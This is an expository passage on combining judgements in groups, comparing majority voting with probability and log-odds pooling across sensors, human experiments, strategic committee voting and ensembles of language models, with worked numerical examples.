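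Thresholding first loses a lot of accuracy when a few agents know a great deal and the group cannot tell from past records who they will be. Suppose that on each of many questions, one of nine agents, picked at random, has evidence that is right 99 per cent of the time, and the other eight guess. Merging the log-odds gives the expert's answer, so it is also right 99 per cent of the time. A majority vote is right only 63 per cent of the time, because the expert's vote counts no more than each guesser's. Weighting votes by past accuracy doesn't help, since over many questions every agent is right about 55 per cent of the time. The group needs to know how sure each agent is on the current question, though in this example letting the guessers abstain would be enough.

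### Thresholds chosen for the group

Engineers have studied early discretising since around 1980, when radar stations could not easily send all their data to one place. In their set-up, each sensor observes something and sends one bit to a fusion centre, which makes the decision. In 1986, Chair and Varshney showed that if the sensors' hit rates and false-alarm rates are fixed, the centre should use the weighted count described earlier.

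Choosing what the sensors should send is harder. Tenney and Sandell showed in 1981 that if observations are independent given the truth, each sensor should compare the strength of its evidence with a threshold. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, reviews the generalisations and explains why this threshold usually doesn't maximise the accuracy of the sensor's own answer. As with a citizen in McMurray's election, a sensor's bit matters only when the others leave the decision open, so the best threshold depends on the other sensors' thresholds and on the quota, and the best messages can be "very poor when viewed as local decisions".

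With two agents in the bell-curve model and m = 0.5, suppose the group answers yes if at least one of them votes yes. If each votes yes whenever its degree of belief is above 0.5, the group is right 69.1 per cent of the time, the same as one agent alone. But an agent's vote changes the result only if the other votes no, which is evidence against the statement, so each should require a stronger belief before voting yes. The best common threshold is about 0.63. Each agent is then right less often on its own, 67.0 per cent of the time instead of 69.1, but the group is right 72.9 per cent of the time. If the group added the two signals before deciding, it would be right 76.0 per cent of the time.

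The advice becomes simpler for large groups. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, proved that with two hypotheses and one-bit messages, identical sensors can all use the same threshold without slowing the rate at which the probability of error falls as the group grows. His formula for that threshold doesn't include the prior probability of the statement. Treating one kind of error as worse than the other has the same effect as changing the prior, so it doesn't change the threshold either. When noise is symmetric, the midpoint is often the best threshold. *One-bit Decentralized Detection with a Rao Test for Multisensor Fusion* (2013) finds this for many kinds of noise.

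In a large group, then, members should not raise their personal thresholds to guard against a harmful false yes, because the quota can do that. The table uses the quorum model of Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues to show how much the group loses if members do raise them. It takes the setting in which a false yes is ten times as bad as a false no, and compares members who raise their own thresholds with members who vote at the midpoint, with the group using the best quota in each case.

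| What each member reports | Rate c at which errors vanish | Members needed, relative to full reports |
|---|---|---|
| Its signal | 0.125 | 1 |
| A vote with the threshold at the midpoint | 0.079 | 1.6 |
| A vote with the threshold set for the member's own decision | 0.036 | 3.4 |

Even with the best quota, the cautious group needs about twice as many members as one that votes at the midpoint.

Small groups can do better with unequal thresholds even if the members are identical. Tsitsiklis gives an example from Tenney and Sandell in which two sensors make separate decisions, and it is far worse for both to be wrong than for one. The sensors should then use different thresholds, so that they rarely give the same answer. When only the group's final answer counts, he found numerically that equal thresholds usually lose little or no accuracy, and that the best threshold for very large groups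 already works well for about ten sensors. If the observations are not independent given the truth, finding the best thresholds quickly becomes intractable.

Accuracy also depends on how the agents are arranged. Suppose the sensors form a chain, in which each one combines its own observation with the previous sensor's yes or no and passes on a new yes or no. If there is a limit to how strong any single observation can be, the error at the end of the chain stays above some positive level, however many sensors there are. If the sensors instead send their bits to a centre that counts them, the error shrinks exponentially as sensors are added. A committee in which each member hears only the previous member's verdict also discretises at every step, and so loses most of the early evidence.

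### Varied and random thresholds

If every agent uses the same threshold, such as 0.5, a vote cannot distinguish a belief of 0.45 from one of 0.05. Varied thresholds can preserve this difference. Suppose each agent draws its own threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and votes yes if its belief is higher. An agent with a belief of 0.45 then votes yes with probability 0.45, so the expected share of yes votes is the average of the agents' beliefs, which is the linear pool.

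In a group of 1,000 where a fifth of the members hold a belief of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, a common threshold of 0.5 gives 20 per cent yes votes. With random thresholds the share is about 55 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so a simple majority almost always gives the same answer as the linear pool. But in a group of five, with one agent at 0.95 and four at 0.45, random thresholds produce a majority for yes only 59 per cent of the time.

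Random voting also reduces accuracy when the agents' evidence is of similar quality. In the bell-curve model with m = 0.5, an agent who votes yes with a probability equal to its belief is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for an agent who uses the midpoint as a threshold. A majority of nine random voters is right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for nine agents who use the threshold. Random voting preserves the average belief in expectation, but this is of little use when the count is too noisy to show it.

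Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, study a milder form of randomness, in which agents usually choose the answer they think better and err more often when the two are close. In their example, experts advise whether to buy a stock that has a one in four chance of rising. An expert puts that chance at 0.4 after a good private signal and at 0 after a bad one. Rational experts say "sell" in both cases, so hearing many of them is no better than hearing one. A noisy expert says "buy" 27 per cent of the time after a good signal and less than 1 per cent of the time after a bad one. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. On average, a single noisy expert scores 0.43 and a rational one 0.50. A team of noisy experts scores 0.51 if the listener combines their answers optimally, because their occasional "buys" reveal good signals.

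The advantage of noisy experts grows with team size. Among 100 noisy experts, about 27 say "buy" if the stock will rise and about 14 if it will fall, so buying when at least 20 say "buy" is right about 95 per cent of the time. A hundred rational experts are still right only 75 per cent of the time, because a threshold of 0.5 does not separate beliefs of 0.4 and 0. If two rational experts said "buy" whenever their belief was above 0.3, and the listener bought only when both did, they would score 0.625, well above two noisy experts. Noise can therefore substitute for a well-placed threshold, but it is useful mainly when nobody knows where to place one.

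Huang and colleagues' main theorem concerns a listener who doesn't know how good the experts' signals are. Such a listener can judge a counting rule by its worst-case shortfall from the rule that an informed listener would use. They prove that simple majority voting has the smallest worst-case shortfall when the experts are noisy enough, with a cut-off that depends on group size. They also tested language models, whose "temperature" setting controls how random their answers are. On puzzles about drawing balls from boxes and on multiple-choice mathematics questions, majorities of three or five answers were more accurate at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0. A single answer at temperature 0 corresponds to the rational expert, and asking again adds little if the model gives the same answer each time.

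### What another round of exchange recovers

A group can also recover lost information by communicating after the first vote. Chamberland and Veeravalli describe a scheme by Swaszek and Willett in which sensors broadcast their decisions, retest their own observations using the decisions they received, and broadcast again until they agree. A version that takes several rounds makes better decisions than a fast one.

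Human groups tend to exchange reasons and choose which ones to mention. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a group that chooses between two options, where the better one has more pieces of evidence in its favour. Each member starts with a small random sample of the evidence, favours the option with more pieces in that sample, and votes. Members who disagree with the result then reveal all their evidence for their own side, everyone updates, and the group votes again. Discussion ends when nobody has anything new to reveal.

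When only members who disagree with the majority reveal evidence, a correct majority can turn into a unanimous mistake. In Bauer and Haret's example, five pieces of evidence support the better option and four support the worse one. Two of the three members each hold two pieces for the better option and one for the worse, so the first vote is correct. The third member is outvoted and reveals two more pieces for the worse option. The other two now each have three pieces for the worse option and two for the better, so they switch. They never reveal their own evidence for the better option, because neither ever disagrees with the group.

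A larger group does not necessarily avoid this. If many members each draw three of these nine pieces, about 60 per cent of them favour the better option, so the first vote is almost certainly right. The dissenters then reveal all four pieces for the worse option. Nobody has more than three for the better one, so everyone switches and the discussion stops at the wrong answer. If each member draws five pieces, the group again starts right and then switches, but about one member in 126 holds all five pieces for the better option and still disagrees. These members reveal their evidence, everyone counts five pieces against four, and the group returns to the right answer. Bauer and Haret show that large groups in their model typically follow this pattern of a correct majority, a reversal and a possible recovery.

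The extra round therefore helps only if members share enough of the evidence. The harm in the model comes from the rule that only dissenters speak. If everyone shared all their evidence at the start, a group that held all nine pieces between them would choose correctly at once.

### Experiments with people

Visual search is well suited to studying groups in which expertise moves from person to person. *The wisdom of crowds for visual search* (Juni and Eckstein, 2017) compared majority voting with averaging the observers' confidence. According to UC Santa Barbara's *The (Extra) Eyes Have It*, the researchers tracked the eyes of undergraduate observers in two tasks. A faint object could be anywhere in the image in one task, but only in one known place in the other. Observers answered yes or no and gave their confidence.

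Pooling helped more in the search task than in the single-location task, but in the search task majority voting gained less than averaging confidence. The eye movements suggest that this was because the object was easy to see when looked at directly and very hard to see otherwise, so people who happened to look at it were highly confident and the rest tended to say that it was absent. In the single-location task everyone looked at the same spot, and a majority vote worked well.

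As an invented example, suppose half the images contain the object. When it is there, each of five observers has a 30 per cent chance of looking straight at it and becoming certain. Everyone else gives a hesitant yes 10 per cent of the time, whether or not the object is there. One observer is right 63.5 per cent of the time, and a majority of five only 62.9 per cent. With a quota of two yes votes, the group is right 76 per cent of the time. If it answers yes only when somebody is certain, it is right 92 per cent of the time. A better quota therefore recovers some of the accuracy lost by majority voting, but recovering the larger part requires distinguishing certain votes from hesitant ones.

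Juni and Eckstein report in *Flexible human collective wisdom* that human groups gradually learned to give up majority rule and follow a minority who were highly confident that a signal was present. Groups that were better at this were more accurate.

*Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (2017) suggests that the benefit of weighting votes by confidence can be small. The study estimated each observer's confidence from measures including brain signals and response times. Groups with an even number of members did significantly better with confidence weighting than with a majority vote. Among odd-sized groups, the brain-signal method beat the majority only for groups of three, and matched it for five, seven and nine. Part of the advantage in even-sized groups probably comes from ties. If a coin toss breaks them, a majority of six equally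 good observers is exactly as accurate as a majority of five, so any information that breaks ties better than a coin will help.

Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled test in *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting*. They put 21 students into seven groups of three. In each of 12 rounds, each member watched a separate rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue discs, with all three sequences generated by the same coin. The coin was either fair or produced red 60 per cent of the time. Each student named the likelier coin and stated a confidence between 50 and 100 per cent. The three then discussed the evidence and gave a joint answer.

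The students saw separate sequences, so their evidence was independent and the researchers could calculate the best answer from all the discs together. The groups gave that answer in 64 of the 84 rounds (76.2 per cent). Adding the log-odds of the students' private answers also gave it in 64 rounds, while a majority vote of the same answers gave it in 56 (66.7 per cent).

The gap of nearly ten points is larger than a group should expect elsewhere, because Meyen and colleagues designed half of the rounds so that the two rules would disagree. In one such scenario, one observer's sequence supported 76 per cent confidence in the biased coin, while the other two observers' sequences each supported 51 per cent confidence in the fair one. A majority of perfect observers would choose the fair coin, although the combined evidence favours the biased one at 75 per cent. In another scenario, the combined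 evidence favoured the best answer by only 54 to 46, so the other coin was only slightly less likely to be right, but choosing it was scored as a full error.

The experiment also shows how people weigh confidence when they talk. A model fitted to the data raises each member's log-odds to a power, where 1 gives the ideal weights and 0 gives a plain majority vote. The average power was 0.67, so the groups took confidence into account but treated members more equally than is ideal. For example, one member at 76 per cent should narrowly outweigh two at 62 per cent on the other side, but with a power of 0.67 the two win. The evidence for this bias is weak, because there were only seven groups and one of two statistical comparisons did not favour including it in the model. The groups were also less sure of their joint answers than the calculation implied.

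In their review of such work, Marshall and colleagues distinguish two benchmarks that experiments sometimes treat as one. In the first, members share their estimates, as in a classic study of groups of up to seven people, and the group applies one threshold to the weighted total. In the second, members share weighted votes, which takes less communication. They also point out that a group may get a rough measure of members' confidence without asking for it. If evidence varies in quality, the time a member takes to decide indicates how likely the decision is to be right, so a quick yes should count for more than a slow one.

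Both benchmarks assume that members' errors are independent, which is doubtful when everyone looks at the same image. Marshall and colleagues argue that pooling is still worthwhile because each observer has their own perceptual noise. UC Santa Barbara's *Wisdom of the Crowds & Group Decisions* adds that flaws in the image, such as an object hiding the target, affect all observers together and reduce the gain. Stated confidence does not always help either. In three tests where people judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face, Kramer and Javorková (2025) found that the plain majority did best and that weighting by average confidence brought no benefit.

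## Overconfidence, shared errors and strategic reports

Combining beliefs is more accurate than counting votes when agents report honest, well-calibrated probabilities based on separate evidence. Real agents often don't meet these conditions. The best argument for thresholding each agent first is that a vote limits how far any one agent can change the result.

### One faulty agent

Suppose nine agents judge a false statement, and each assigns it a probability of 0.35. Then one of them malfunctions and reports 0.999.

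| Rule | All nine at 0.35 | Eight at 0.35, one at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 of 9: no | 1 of 9: no |
| Linear pool | 0.35: no | 0.42: no |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.35: no | 0.55: yes |
| Multiplicative pool, prior 0.5 | 0.004: no | 0.88: yes |

One agent's fault reverses the decision under both rules that use log-odds. It raises the linear pool by only 0.07. Three agents would have to fail in the same way before the linear pool gave the wrong answer, and five before the majority vote did.

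A faulty agent still decides a majority vote when the other eight agents split four to four. In the bell-curve model with m = 0.5, when all nine agents work, adding log-odds is right 93 per cent of the time and a majority vote 89 per cent. If one agent instead reports 0.999 or 0.001 at random, adding log-odds is right only 58 per cent of the time, because a faulty report on the wrong side usually outweighs the other eight agents. The linear pool falls to 85 per cent and the vote to 86. Voting is therefore more accurate than adding log-odds if such faults affect more than about 13 per cent of questions, which requires each agent to fail only about once in seventy questions.

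### When confidence misleads

People rarely malfunction this badly, but relying on their confidence can still mislead a group. In a pair with a prior and threshold of 0.5, for example, the linear pool and the log-odds rules all give the more confident member's answer.

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose a display, and pairs who disagreed talked until they reached a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity s, meaning how sharply their choices responded to the difference in contrast. They compared several models of what the members tell each other, and the one that fitted best predicts

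sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

This formula results if each member conveys the evidence in units of their own uncertainty and the pair gives both reports equal weight. Two equally sensitive people are then 1.41 times as sensitive together as either is alone. If the weaker member has half the sensitivity of the better one, the pair is only 1.06 times as sensitive as the better member, and if the weaker member has a quarter, the pair is 0.88 times as sensitive. The pair does worse than its better member would alone when the weaker member has less than about 41 per cent of the better one's sensitivity. This happens because the pair weights the two reports equally, although the better member's should count for more. Overconfidence is not the cause, since the model assumes that both members convey their confidence accurately.

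The experiments were small but agreed with the model. In one, 15 pairs whose members had similar ability did better than their better members. In another, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to one member's display on some trials, and most pairs with a ratio below 0.4 did worse than the better member alone. The gain came from sharing confidence, since 14 pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial.

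Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found a similar gain without any conversation. In a version of the same visual task, 38 people worked alone and rated their confidence from 50 to 100 per cent. Koriat then matched them by accuracy into 19 artificial pairs and took the more confident member's answer on each trial. Those answers were right 69.9 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for the better member of each pair. Taking the most confident answer from three people raised the figure to 71.9 per cent. In Koriat's supplementary results, the rule raised accuracy from 78.4 to 81.4 per cent in a quiz about which of two European countries is larger.

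The rule backfired on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat reused data from people who had judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was bigger, including some deliberately misleading pairs. On the ordinary pairs, the more confident member was right 85.9 per cent of the time and the better member 82.5. On the misleading pairs, the more confident member was right only 19.9 per cent of the time, against 26.6 for the better member and 31.9 for the less confident one. Koriat predicts the same for general knowledge. The more confident of two people will probably be right about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, but wrong about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia.

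According to Koriat, people answer such questions by sampling clues from a pool that they largely share, and their confidence reflects how well the sampled clues agree. If 70 per cent of the clues point to Sydney and each person samples five, about 84 per cent of people choose Sydney. Of these, 63 per cent have at least four clues supporting their answer, compared with 19 per cent of those who choose Canberra. People who choose the popular answer therefore tend to be more confident, and that answer is usually but not always correct.

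Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had 40 pairs of students judge 16 pairs of lines, half of which were misleading. On the misleading half, students answering alone were right 33 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 72 per cent. Discussion made them less accurate and more confident, and where the joint answer was wrong, confidence rose from 72 to 80 per cent. When partners disagreed, they chose the more confident partner's answer only 58 per cent of the time.

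A vote would also fail on these questions. If each person is right 26 per cent of the time, a majority of three independent people is right only 17 per cent of the time. These experiments also don't show how common misleading questions are, because Koriat selected them. Ralph Hertwig, commenting on the 2012 results in The Psychologist, asked whether anyone could recognise such questions in advance. A group that could recognise them would know when to follow its least confident member.

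### Recalibrating before merging

Supporters of merging can reply that a group can adjust for an agent's overconfidence. If the faulty agent's past statements at 0.999 came true nine times in ten, the group can treat its report as 0.9. The log-odds of the nine agents then sum to −2.75 and the group's belief is 0.06, so the group answers correctly again. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017) describes a successful correction of this kind. People forecasting film revenues guessed too low, especially for the biggest hits. Raising their estimates to correct for this pattern made them considerably more accurate on films that had not been used to measure it.

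Recalibrating extreme confidence requires a long record. Suppose an agent has said 0.999 a hundred times and been right every time. An agent whose true success rate is 0.97 has about a 5 per cent chance of the same perfect record, so the group can't safely rule that rate out. The log-odds are 6.9 for 0.999 and 3.5 for 0.97, so using the lower rate could halve the agent's weight. A record also averages over many questions, so it can show that an agent is overconfident in general, but not that the present question is misleading or that the agent has just broken down.

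A simpler correction, which needs no record of right and wrong answers, is to rescale everyone's confidence so that each person has the same average and spread. Koriat did this in 2012 with people of matched ability. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, tried it on 29 real pairs whose members differed more. Rescaling helped when the weaker member had more than about 60 per cent of the better one's sensitivity. Below that it did harm, because part of the difference in average confidence had reflected a real difference in ability. Both effects were small. Below the same 60 per cent mark, following the more confident member was also worse than relying on the better member. Unequal pairs who decided together did better than they would have by following the more confident member. They tended to follow the member whose confidence was the better guide to accuracy,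 which suggests they were informally recalibrating each other.

### Shared errors

Correcting agents individually does not help if they all make the same mistake. When several radiologists read the same poor X-ray, an example from Meyen and colleagues, their combined opinions may be no more informative than one.

The bell-curve model can include this by making part of the noise common to all agents. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' signals once the truth is fixed. The average of n signals then has variance (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, whereas it would be 1/n for independent signals. The group is as accurate as a smaller group of independent agents, with

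effective number of agents = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 25 agents and ρ = 0.2, the effective number of independent agents is 25/5.8 = 4.3, and it never exceeds 1/ρ = 5 however many agents join. At m = 0.5, adding the 25 agents' signals gives the right decision 85 per cent of the time, compared with 99.4 per cent if the agents were independent. A majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 97.8 per cent. The shared error therefore lowers accuracy by about 14 percentage points under both procedures, while turning each signal into a vote lowers it by less than 2.

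Koriat's data show the effect on a small scale. Two different people's answers had a correlation of only 0.02, and on ordinary questions the more confident answers were 6.6 percentage points more accurate than the less confident ones. When the same person answered twice, a week apart, the correlation was 0.63 and the accuracy difference fell to 2.7 points. By the formula, the answers from two people count as about 1.96 independent opinions, and the two answers from one person count as about 1.23.

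Adding log-odds performs worst here because it treats 25 overlapping opinions as 25 separate pieces of evidence. In the same example, the multiplicative pool gives one answer a probability above 99 per cent in 82 per cent of cases, and that answer is wrong nearly one time in ten. This overconfidence does not change the decision at a threshold of 0.5, but it does at higher thresholds. In the table, a false yes carries a loss of 9 and a false no a loss of 1, so the threshold is 0.9, and the statement is true half the time.

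| Procedure, 25 agents with ρ = 0.2 | Says yes when false | Says no when true | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say no | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Add the log-odds | 11% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Average the log-odds | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Average the log-odds and multiply by 4.3 | 2% | 51% | 0.34 |
| Vote with a threshold of 0.5 and a quota of 19 | 2% | 56% | 0.36 |

Adding the log-odds does worse than ignoring the agents. Averaging them is too cautious, since the average almost never reaches 0.9. In this model, the right extremising factor, by which the average log-odds are multiplied, is exactly the effective number of agents. A vote with a well-chosen quota does nearly as well. To choose the factor or the quota, a group needs some idea of how much its members' errors overlap, and it can get this only from past decisions or from knowing where their information came from.

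### Exaggerated reports

Agents may also misstate their beliefs on purpose. Suppose four members of a committee give a statement a probability of 0.4 and a fifth gives it 0.6, and the committee uses a linear pool with a threshold of 0.5. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 0.44 and the answer is no. If the fifth member reports 1 instead, the average is 0.52 and the answer is yes. In a majority vote, the fifth member casts one yes vote whether their belief is 0.6 or 1, so exaggerating gains nothing. Under the log-odds rules, a report of 0.9 would be enough to change the answer to yes, and a report closer to 1 could overcome far stronger opposition.

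The other four can exaggerate too, by reporting 0. If every member reports either 0 or 1, the linear pool is the share of members who said 1, so a committee of partisans that asks for probabilities may end up counting votes. Exaggeration is also unfair to members who answer honestly, because a report of 0.6 raises the average less than a report of 1.

In *Strategy-proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List call a voting rule manipulable if some member can bring the group's answer on a statement into line with their own by submitting judgements they do not hold. They prove that a rule that accepts every consistent and complete set of judgements cannot be manipulated exactly when it is independent and monotonic. A rule is independent if the group's answer on a statement depends only on the members' answers to that statement, and monotonic if an extra yes never turns a group yes into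 a no.

If the rule is independent, a member who thinks the answer is yes can influence the group's decision on a statement only by how they vote on that statement. If the rule is monotonic, voting yes never makes the group less likely to decide yes. For a single yes-or-no question, any rule that accepts the statement when yes votes reach a fixed quota has both properties. Requiring independence causes serious problems when a group decides several linked questions.

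The theorem is about opportunities to manipulate, but whether honesty is in a member's interest also depends on what the member wants. Dietrich and List prove that an immune rule gives members no reason to lie if they want the group's answers to match their own. They contrast this with the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but will pay higher taxes if the group says so. That owner has a reason to vote no under any rule in which the vote could matter. Voting yes or no limits how far the owner can misreport a belief, but it doesn't remove the reason to misreport it.

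### Voting against one's own opinion

Even members who all want only the right answer may have a reason not to vote as they believe. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, show that sincere voting by everyone is generally not an equilibrium, meaning that if the others vote sincerely, someone can do better by voting differently.

The credulous voters described earlier, for example, vote yes 91 per cent of the time if a statement is true and 64 per cent if it is false. In a group of three under majority rule, one member's vote matters only if the other two split. The probability of a split is 2 × 0.91 × 0.09 = 16 per cent if the statement is true and 2 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 46 per cent if it is false. A split is therefore evidence against the statement and multiplies its odds by 0.36. A member who gives the statement a probability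 of 0.6 should lower it to 0.35 in the only case where their vote counts, and so should vote no.

This does not contradict Dietrich and List, whose voters want the group to agree with them, so the others' votes give them no reason to change their own. Jurors who only want the right verdict instead treat the others' votes as evidence about what is true.

Strategic voting can help the group. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, describe a committee of three in which two members are right two thirds of the time and the third is always right, but votes are secret and count equally. If all vote honestly, the majority is right 8/9 of the time. If one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel and the expert decides, so the committee is always right.

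Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also prove that honest voting is rational if each vote's weight matches its reliability, because the weights already give the expert enough influence. With equal votes, they find that the best quota is the same whether members vote honestly or strategically. That result fails if members can also adjust how sure they must be before they vote yes.

A unanimity rule gives jurors the strongest incentive to vote against their own opinion. Suppose three jurors each have independent evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at first. A juror whose evidence suggests innocence can change the result only if the other two vote guilty. If those two vote honestly, the odds of guilt in that case are (7/3) × (7/3) × (3/7), or 7 to 3, so the juror should vote guilty.

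*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested theories of strategic voting with groups of three and six. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict although their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as theory predicts. Theory also predicted that groups would convict more innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, but they convicted fewer. The researchers could explain both findings by assuming that people vote strategically but make mistakes.

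### Conflicting interests and coarse reports

Committee members who weigh the two errors differently also have a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose Ana would say yes above 0.4 and Ben only above 0.6. They have independent evidence and a prior of 0.5, and the group applies Ben's threshold to their combined log-odds. Ana wants a yes whenever the total exceeds −0.41, but the group requires 0.41. She can get the decision she wants by adding 0.81 to her own log-odds, so that she reports a belief of 0.5 as 0.69. If Ben expects this, he subtracts 0.81 from whatever she reports, and she then gains by adding more. Because she always gains by reporting slightly more than Ben expects, there is no equilibrium in which her reports reveal her exact belief.

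Ana can't make such small adjustments when she must answer yes or no. She can only switch her answer, and lying is worthwhile to her only if her belief is close to the boundary between the two. Li, Rosen and Suen (2001) reach this conclusion in general in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*. When preferences differ, no member's report ever lets the others work out that member's exact evidence. Members instead sort their evidence into a few ranked categories, which results in a voting procedure. The categories depend on how far the members' interests diverge. Li and colleagues find that the reports still convey some information, and that the committee decides better on behalf of its average member than any individual would alone.

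The calculation that two-valued votes keep only about 64 per cent of the information overstates what a divided committee loses by voting, because its members would not have reported the rest truthfully. Even a small conflict makes reports coarse, as Celik and Severinov note in a later paper on the same problem. Mistakes in their model are worst when members observe opposite signals that confirm their biases.

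### Rules that limit each agent's influence

A group can limit each agent's influence without reducing every opinion to a vote. The next table compares several such rules for nine agents and a threshold of 0.5. The first two columns use the bell-curve model with m = 0.5, with and without a faulty agent that reports 0.999 or 0.001 at random. In the last column, one agent has evidence that is right 99 per cent of the time, and the other eight know nothing.

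| Rule | All nine working | One faulty | One expert, eight who know nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the log-odds | 93% | 58% | 99% |
| Linear pool | 93% | 85% | 99% |
| Majority vote | 89% | 86% | 63% |
| Median opinion | 89% | 86% | 50% |
| Drop the highest and lowest, add the other log-odds | 93% | 88% | 50% |
| Cap each opinion at 0.1 and 0.9, then add the log-odds | 93% | 86% | 99% |

The median usually gives the same decision as a majority vote in an odd-sized group and resists exaggeration just as well. In the committee with four members at 0.4 and one at 0.6, the median stays at 0.4 even if the fifth member reports 1. But the median ignores how far an opinion lies from the middle. In the last column, eight agents have a belief of exactly 0.5, so the median is also 0.5 and the group has to toss a coin.

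A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest opinions and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end loses almost no accuracy when all agents have similar evidence, and it removes a single faulty report. It also removes the report of a single expert, because trimming depends only on how extreme an opinion is. A group should trim only if it expects a lone extreme opinion to be mistaken more often than well informed.

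Capped log-odds do well in all three columns. Honest agents in the bell-curve model seldom go beyond 0.9, so the cap rarely affects them, and an expert capped from 0.99 to 0.9 still outweighs colleagues who have no opinion. The cap hurts when one agent's near-certainty is justified and the others lean the opposite way. Suppose a chemist who has run the decisive test is justifiably at 0.999, while four colleagues with independent but weaker evidence are at 0.2. Adding the log-odds gives a group probability of 0.80 without the cap and 0.03 with it.

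Neither trimming one opinion at each end nor capping opinions at 0.9 protects a group from agents that fail together. In the example of nine agents at 0.35, the decision reverses under either rule if two of them report 0.999 instead. The median and the majority vote keep the original decision until five agents fail.

For subjective-logic opinions, the corresponding limit is the minimum uncertainty that Raumer and colleagues proposed against malicious devices. A minimum of 0.1 means that no agent counts as having more than 18 observations. Suppose one agent has 998 observations and puts the probability at 0.3, while four others have 18 each and put it at 0.6. Averaging fusion gives 0.32 without the limit and 0.54 with it, so a threshold of 0.5 gives a no without the limit and a yes with it. The limit is worth having only if agents overstate their evidence more often than one agent really has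 fifty times as much evidence as the others.

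## Votes and confidence in groups of AI models

Groups of language models often have both unreliable confidence and shared errors. They are easy to assemble, since a developer can ask one model the same question a hundred times or ask ten different models, but the developer must then turn the answers into one.

### Where a model's graded opinion comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. Developers get a graded opinion from it in three main ways. Stated confidence is a number the model writes after its answer because the prompt asks for one. Token probability is the probability the model gave to the answer it wrote. On a yes-or-no question, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can be rescaled to sum to 1. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, so six yes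 answers out of eight give 0.75. The samples can differ because models usually choose tokens partly at random.

The three measures can differ widely. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It gave almost every answer a rating of 85 or more, and these ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with its token probabilities.

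Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tested a variant in which a model's confidence is the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, right answers scored higher than wrong ones only 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Agreement among eight samples ranked right answers above wrong ones about 70 per cent of the time. Sakai and colleagues regard the poor result as specific to a small model sampled with a lot of randomness.

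Stated confidence can still be useful after correction. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, averaged three stated confidences for each answer and recalibrated the averages on questions with known answers. The corrected numbers worked about as well as token probabilities in their system.

When several models each give several samples, counting all the answers together can give a different result from letting each model vote. Suppose three models answer a question eight times each and say "yes" 8, 3 and 3 times. If each model casts one vote for its more frequent answer, "no" wins by two to one. If all 24 answers are counted together, "yes" wins by 14 to 10. This count is a linear pool of the models' "yes" shares (1, 0.375 and 0.375), so it is a combine-first procedure even though it looks like a vote.

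Majority voting over repeated samples became the default in 2023 under the name self-consistency. The same year, ReConcile had different models discuss a question and then weighted their votes by the confidence they stated.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared five rules for choosing a group answer, using the same answers from teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The teams answered 724 hard exam questions with four options, 1,017 arithmetic word problems and 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. One rule was the plain vote, in which the most frequent answer wins. The others weighted votes by stated confidence or by token probability, dropped the least confident quarter of the votes, or took the single most confident answer.

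Weighting by stated confidence gave nearly the same results as the plain vote. This follows from the confidence numbers the model wrote, because if every weight lies between 85 and 100, one vote can never outweigh two. The other rules changed accuracy by less than 1.3 percentage points on average and by about 5 at most, mainly in small teams. The largest changes came from taking the single most confident answer. The test may understate how much good weights can help, because the agents had already revised their answers, in some conditions after reading each other's. On the exam questions they nearly all agreed by then, so there was little disagreement for weights to settle.

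Training can make a model's confidence more useful for voting. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model at several points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately, four times at each point. A small added network, called a probe, used the model's internal state to estimate how likely the model was to answer correctly from there. The model received a reward for a correct final answer and a further reward if the probe's confidence was higher at points where the model usually answered correctly than at points where it usually failed.

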